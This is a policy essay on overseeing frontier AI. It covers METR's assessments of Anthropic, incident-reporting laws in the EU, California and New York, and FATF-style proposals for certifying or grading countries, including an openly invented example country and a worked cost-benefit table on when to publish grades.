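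METR's first reports on Anthropic after the October announcement show how much can depend on these terms. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to share its main conclusions about risk.

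METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A ranker who relied on the public report would have missed this.

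In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) questions whether such an arrangement is a real check, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many friends at the labs, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. The last point seems the strongest, because METR depends on an invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is some evidence of independence, though they disagreed about a warning threshold and not about whether to stop a release.

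Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and Cotra thinks researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. Removing the evidence therefore harms other scientists as well as the public. If METR has found a good way to measure research speed, others can't check it or use it at another lab.

### What labs must tell regulators

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which keeps the reports confidential. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed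 report on each of these models, while the public may see only a summary.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

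The laws differ in which incidents they cover as well as in their deadlines. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that lost its best model to a foreign spy could therefore have to tell the EU within a week but not have to tell California at all. The laws also don't require regulators to share what they learn with other countries, so the Chinese and Japanese governments may never hear about a fault reported to the AI Office.

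The US government also keeps some of its standards private. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of advanced models but did not release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Withholding it may keep useful details from attackers, but outsiders can't judge whether officials apply the framework evenly to competing companies.

### Safety practices and security weaknesses

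Most of the AI Safety Index covers information that would not help a thief, such as whether a lab protects whistleblowers or has kept its promises.

The institute says it can't assess how well labs protect their model weights, because labs rarely disclose this. The lack of a public grade is probably for the best, since a low grade for a lab could help thieves choose a target even more than a low national score could. An assessor with inside access could check the protections and report only to the lab and its regulator.

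Resistance to misuse falls in between. Criminals can learn from FAR.AI's results which model is cheapest to abuse, but they could have found that out themselves for a few hundred dollars. Customers can also learn which product to avoid. A company that runs its model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards within days, but nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded.

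## What would a public, graduated or confidential scheme for AI look like?

Most proposals for judging how countries govern AI borrow from aviation or anti-money-laundering schemes, in which an international body checks governments and other countries act on the results. No group of governments has yet set up such a scheme for AI. The closest existing scheme, which the OECD runs for the G7, publishes companies' own accounts of their practices without grading them. All of these designs are hard to apply to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models.

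### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for governments to create an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. Each country's own regulator would license and inspect its companies, while the organization would check that the country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. The result would be a public list showing only whether each country is certified.

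Trager and colleagues describe three kinds of licence as an example of such rules. A company would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations. It would also need a licence to develop such models, which would depend on its security and past conduct. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. These numbers are already out of date. The EU's AI Act later set its training threshold for the riskiest models ten times as high, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting theirs.

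Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import goods made anywhere with AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to export AI chips there. In a stronger version of the plan, a government must write these bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. This is meant to stop governments from leaving the punishment of an offender to others, a common problem with international agreements. The bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to keep trading with the offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. The drawback, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that if one large market left, others could follow.

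The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an AI model, let alone which country the model came from.

The plan protects companies' secrets with what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". National regulators inspect the laboratories, and the international organization examines only the regulators. American and Chinese companies are much more likely to accept this than to accept foreign inspectors. But the organization would have to judge inspections it cannot observe, so a government could satisfy it with good laws and a regulator that appears active. Trager and colleagues want the organization to assess results as well as laws, as the FATF tries to do.

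Some secrets would affect even how the rules should be written. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit based on computing power becomes ten times too lax, and the laboratory's government may not want to tell anyone. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's procedures for handling intelligence, but accept that this would only partly solve the problem.

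Small countries could ask the organization to inspect their companies directly, which would be cheaper than setting up their own agencies. But the organization might then know more about these companies than about more important ones elsewhere.

Trager and colleagues find the FATF's record encouraging, citing a rise in countries' compliance with its standards from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. The figures therefore suggest only that certification would change laws.

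### The money-laundering lists as a model

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, which Shankar wrote for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, argued that the process could grow as the FATF did. The FATF also started as a G7 project, and its 40 members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. It encouraged each country to set up a financial intelligence unit working to similar standards, and Shankar thought that government AI safety institutes could play the same role. Regional bodies could then adapt the common standards to local risks.

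He was less sure about copying the grey and black lists. In his account, a listing hurts a country because less money flows in. To get a similar effect with AI, governments would have to restrict a listed country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, and the G7 would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. The case for copying the lists is even weaker if a typical FATF listing doesn't drive much money away, as the re-analysis of lending data suggests.

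Restricting access is at least possible. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) anticipated that future rules might keep powerful AI out of countries that govern it badly, and the short-lived US export tiers would have rationed AI chips by country. But those tiers depended on one government's control of the chip supply.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, is more optimistic. She used to chair the FATF's risk group and believes the FATF changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for a treaty. For AI, she would start with a few norms that already have wide support. Panels of experts from governments and companies would then judge countries and companies by real-world results, because technical procedures go out of date within months. Those that complied would gain trust, market access and cooperation, while the rest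 would face escalating consequences.

Judging countries by results works badly when the result that matters is a rare disaster. Suppose a careless country has a 5% chance of a serious AI accident each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a panel that judged it by its record would probably give it full marks for the whole decade.

Other proposals would supervise companies domestically rather than grade countries. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry pays for and the SEC supervises. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a body could become the national regulator that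 Trager and colleagues' plan requires, but it would be a poor judge of Chinese companies because Beijing would have no reason to trust it.

### Reporting and comparing without a country grade

Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to report each year on how they follow the Hiroshima process's code of conduct, whose 11 actions include identifying risks, sharing information and securing models. The OECD publishes the reports in full and does not grade them.

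According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify its answers. Listing an organization does not mean that the OECD endorses or certifies it. The OECD can remove an organization that stops reporting or acts against its own report, though somebody else would usually have to notice the problem.

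Participation has grown steadily, as shown by figures in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American policy group, and in an announcement by the OECD (2026):

- Mid-2024: 20 organizations in 10 countries took part in a pilot
- April 2025: 17 organizations published the first reports
- May 4, 2026: 25 had published reports
- May 29, 2026: more than 50 had pledged to report under a simpler second version

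The first group included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School, but no Chinese members. Fayston has pledged to report again, and the company that runs the Paris metro has joined the new list. The OECD designed the second version to attract small organizations, so the higher total is weak evidence of how much of the most dangerous work the scheme covers.

Mistral is also on the list of pledges, although it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Perhaps it objects less to writing a public report than to being graded. But Mistral is French, and France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, which gave the company another reason to sign up.

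CAIDP welcomed the scheme but told G7 leaders in 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect people's rights, and asked for enforceable rules. The bigger problem for safety is that companies write their own reports and can leave out whatever embarrasses them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an assessment led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also compares countries without giving them overall scores. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They deliberately left out overall scores, even though Zeng also leads the group behind two indices that rank countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, is also a co-author of the certification plan.

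This can show a ministry that it is weak on one subject without producing a headline that it came 19th, although a journalist could still try to count up the tiers. The results are also more useful than a total score. About two thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries.

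### One country under three schemes

Varland is an invented country with one company that trains advanced AI models. About 300 employees can copy the models' weights, far more than need to, and no law requires the company to report incidents. Eight months after an international scheme begins, the company discovers that an intruder has been inside its network for weeks and may have taken a model.

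The table shows how three possible schemes would deal with Varland. The dates are also invented.

| | Public tier list | Graduated listing | Confidential review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Varland must reveal | Nothing beyond its published laws | Its rules, inspection records and security arrangements, to official assessors | Its security arrangements, to a few visiting engineers |
| Who acts | Newspapers, opposition parties, investors and other governments | The assessors, and the public only after a missed deadline | The company and its ministry |
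| When pressure begins | Month 6, when the list comes out | Month 3, with a private list of steps and dates | Month 3, with private advice and no deadline |

Under the public list, the ranker reads Varland's laws, finds no reporting rule and puts the country in the lowest tier. The opposition complains, and the government drafts a bill. Security for model weights is harder to grade, because governments often keep security rules secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security for this reason. If the ranker gives Varland a low mark for security anyway, thieves learn which company to target.

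When the company finds the intruder in month 8, the ministry keeps quiet because it hopes to leave the lowest tier in the next edition. Varland may well have a reporting law by the end of the third year, judging by how long governments took to respond to bad trafficking grades. But Varland will not have told the foreign companies and police forces that needed to know about the stolen model.

Under graduated listing, the assessors ask Varland to restrict access to the weights by month 6 and to have a reporting rule in force by month 15. If it misses the later deadline, they publish that it has no rule, but they never publish anything about the weights. The ministry has some reason to tell them about the intruder if, under the scheme, prompt reports count in its favour and can't lower its grade. Otherwise, it has as much reason to hide the theft as it had under the public list.

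This scheme is most likely to fail at the deadline. If Varland asked for six more months and an ally supported the request, other countries would learn that the dates are negotiable. The FATF, which uses a similar sequence, has let Vietnam run well past its deadlines. A government could also refuse to let the assessors in, so the scheme would need a rule requiring it to publish refusals.

The confidential review works best for securing the model weights. Varland shows the visiting engineers everything because they will publish nothing, and within weeks the company cuts the number of people with access to the weights from 300 to 20. It needs little persuading because the weights are its most valuable property. The cut may even keep the intruder from getting the model.

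But the review does nothing about the missing law. The company doesn't want the law, voters don't know it is missing, and the engineers can only recommend it. If the theft happens anyway, the ministry may ask the engineers for help, but the engineers have promised secrecy and can't warn other countries unless Varland agrees.

Varland's two weaknesses therefore need different treatment. A deadline backed by the threat of publication suits the missing law, because anyone can check that the law is missing and the company would rather not have one. The weak protection of model weights is better kept private, because the company already wants to fix it and publication would help thieves.

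### When is publication worth it?

A ranker can put this reasoning into a simple test, which is to publish a grade when:

- expected gain from added compliance > expected loss from withheld information + refused access + exposed weaknesses

"Added" compliance is what the government does beyond what it would have done after a private request. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the test works.

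Let c be the ranker's credibility with Varland's government, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose that fixing either weakness is worth 40 points and that c is also the chance that a public grade brings about the fix. The expected gain is 40c points. Officials who think the ranker is hostile are more likely to stop helping, so withheld information subtracts 20 × (1 − c) points and refused access subtracts 15 × (1 − c).

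Exposing the missing law does only 1 point of harm, since anyone can already read Varland's laws. Exposing the weak protection of weights does 50c points of harm, because thieves also pay more attention to a credible ranker.

| Credibility (c) | Expected gain | Expected loss: missing law | Publish? | Expected loss: weak protection of weights | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 16 + 12 + 1 = 29 | No | 16 + 12 + 10 = 38 | No |
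| 0.5 | 20 | 10 + 7.5 + 1 = 18.5 | Yes, narrowly | 10 + 7.5 + 25 = 42.5 | No |
| 0.8 | 32 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | Yes | 4 + 3 + 40 = 47 | No |

The gain overtakes the loss for the missing law when credibility reaches 0.48. It never does for the weights, because even a ranker with complete credibility would gain 40 points and lose 50.

The answer depends heavily on assuming that governments hide less from a ranker they respect. They might hide just as much, because a bad grade from a respected ranker does more damage. If the loss from withheld information and refused access were always the full 35 points, the ranker would need a credibility of 0.9 before it should publish even the missing law. Terman and Voeten's work on friendly critics gives some support to the first assumption, but it did not cover what information governments shared, so it is hard to know which is closer to the truth.

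Credibility also varies with the audience. An American ranker might have a credibility of 0.8 in London and 0.2 in Beijing. If it applied the test to each country separately, it would publish the finding that Britain lacks the law but keep the same finding about China private. Britain could reasonably call this a double standard, and the ranker's credibility in London would fall.

### Who could judge the United States and China?

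Trager and colleagues accept that the most powerful countries pose a difficult problem for their plan. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want safe air travel, and none of them wants more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they can support the bodies that carry out inspections in those fields. But they compete in AI, and some may see an inspection as a chance to learn a rival's secrets.

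Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats on the organization's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also let them shape the standards the organization used to judge them. Threatening to withhold certificates wouldn't help much either, because although a small country would suffer if it lost access to American chips, few countries could manage without all the products American AI had helped to make.

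The United States has some experience of being graded, both by itself and by other countries. For years its trafficking report graded other governments but not the United States. The Obama administration added a US grade because Secretary of State Hillary Clinton thought a country that criticized others should also criticize itself, according to The Fuller Project, a news organization. The State Department put the United States in Tier 1, the highest tier, and kept it there through the 2019 report.

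That year the department moved Denmark down to Tier 2, partly for failing to protect migrant victims. The Fuller Project found that the American government had also been making life harder for foreign victims, and that federal trafficking investigations had fallen from 783 to 657 in a year. These findings may not have justified downgrading the United States. But the officials who decided worked for the government they were grading, so its Tier 1 grade was weak evidence of its performance, whether or not it was deserved.

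The FATF's record is better, because other countries do the judging. The FATF rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on revealing who really owns a company until 2024, when it raised the rating to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The FACT Coalition's *FACT Sheets* link the upgrade to reforms such as the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to disclose their true owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that requirement.

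Assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and the FATF published its evaluation around the start of December. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reported that the FATF rated American transparency about ownership as "low" and put the country in enhanced follow-up, which means closer monitoring. The FATF also found gaps in how the United States regulates professionals outside the financial sector, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

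An international body can publish serious criticism of its most powerful member, and that member will let the assessors in. The United States let FATF assessors in four months after it stayed away from its own human rights review at the United Nations. It probably treated the two differently because American governments helped to create the FATF and use it to put pressure on other countries, which they could no longer do if it collapsed. Washington and Beijing might also accept criticism from an AI body if each of them found it useful.

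Published criticism from the FATF falls well short of grey-listing. Before the result of the US evaluation came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the United States would ever be listed, and whether it would respond to criticism "with reform or bluster". The FATF's consensus rule would let the United States block its own listing. China is in a similar position. The FATF found serious weaknesses in China's ownership rules in 2019 and put the country in enhanced follow-up, but has never listed it.

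This isn't clear proof of favouritism. After the 2024 upgrade, the United States was compliant or largely compliant with 32 of the FATF's 40 recommendations, and one bad failing doesn't justify putting a country on the grey list. The new round of evaluations also gives each country a list of actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). If the United States misses its deadlines, the FATF's response will be a better test of fairness.

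Some analysts would put off grading and start with a narrow exchange between the United States and China. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, suggests that governments report AI incidents within about 72 hours. It argues that countries almost never start by negotiating a complete set of rules for a new technology, and that aviation and nuclear safety both grew out of small practical steps. Wagman also thinks an understanding between the two countries is essential, but that only a larger group such as the G20 could make restraint last.

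A promise to report accidents doesn't require anyone to rank countries and embarrasses nobody in public, so it is much easier for both governments to accept. But either could easily break it without being caught. If China reports nothing for a year, the US can't tell whether Chinese companies had no accidents or the Chinese government hid them, and China would have the same doubt about American companies.
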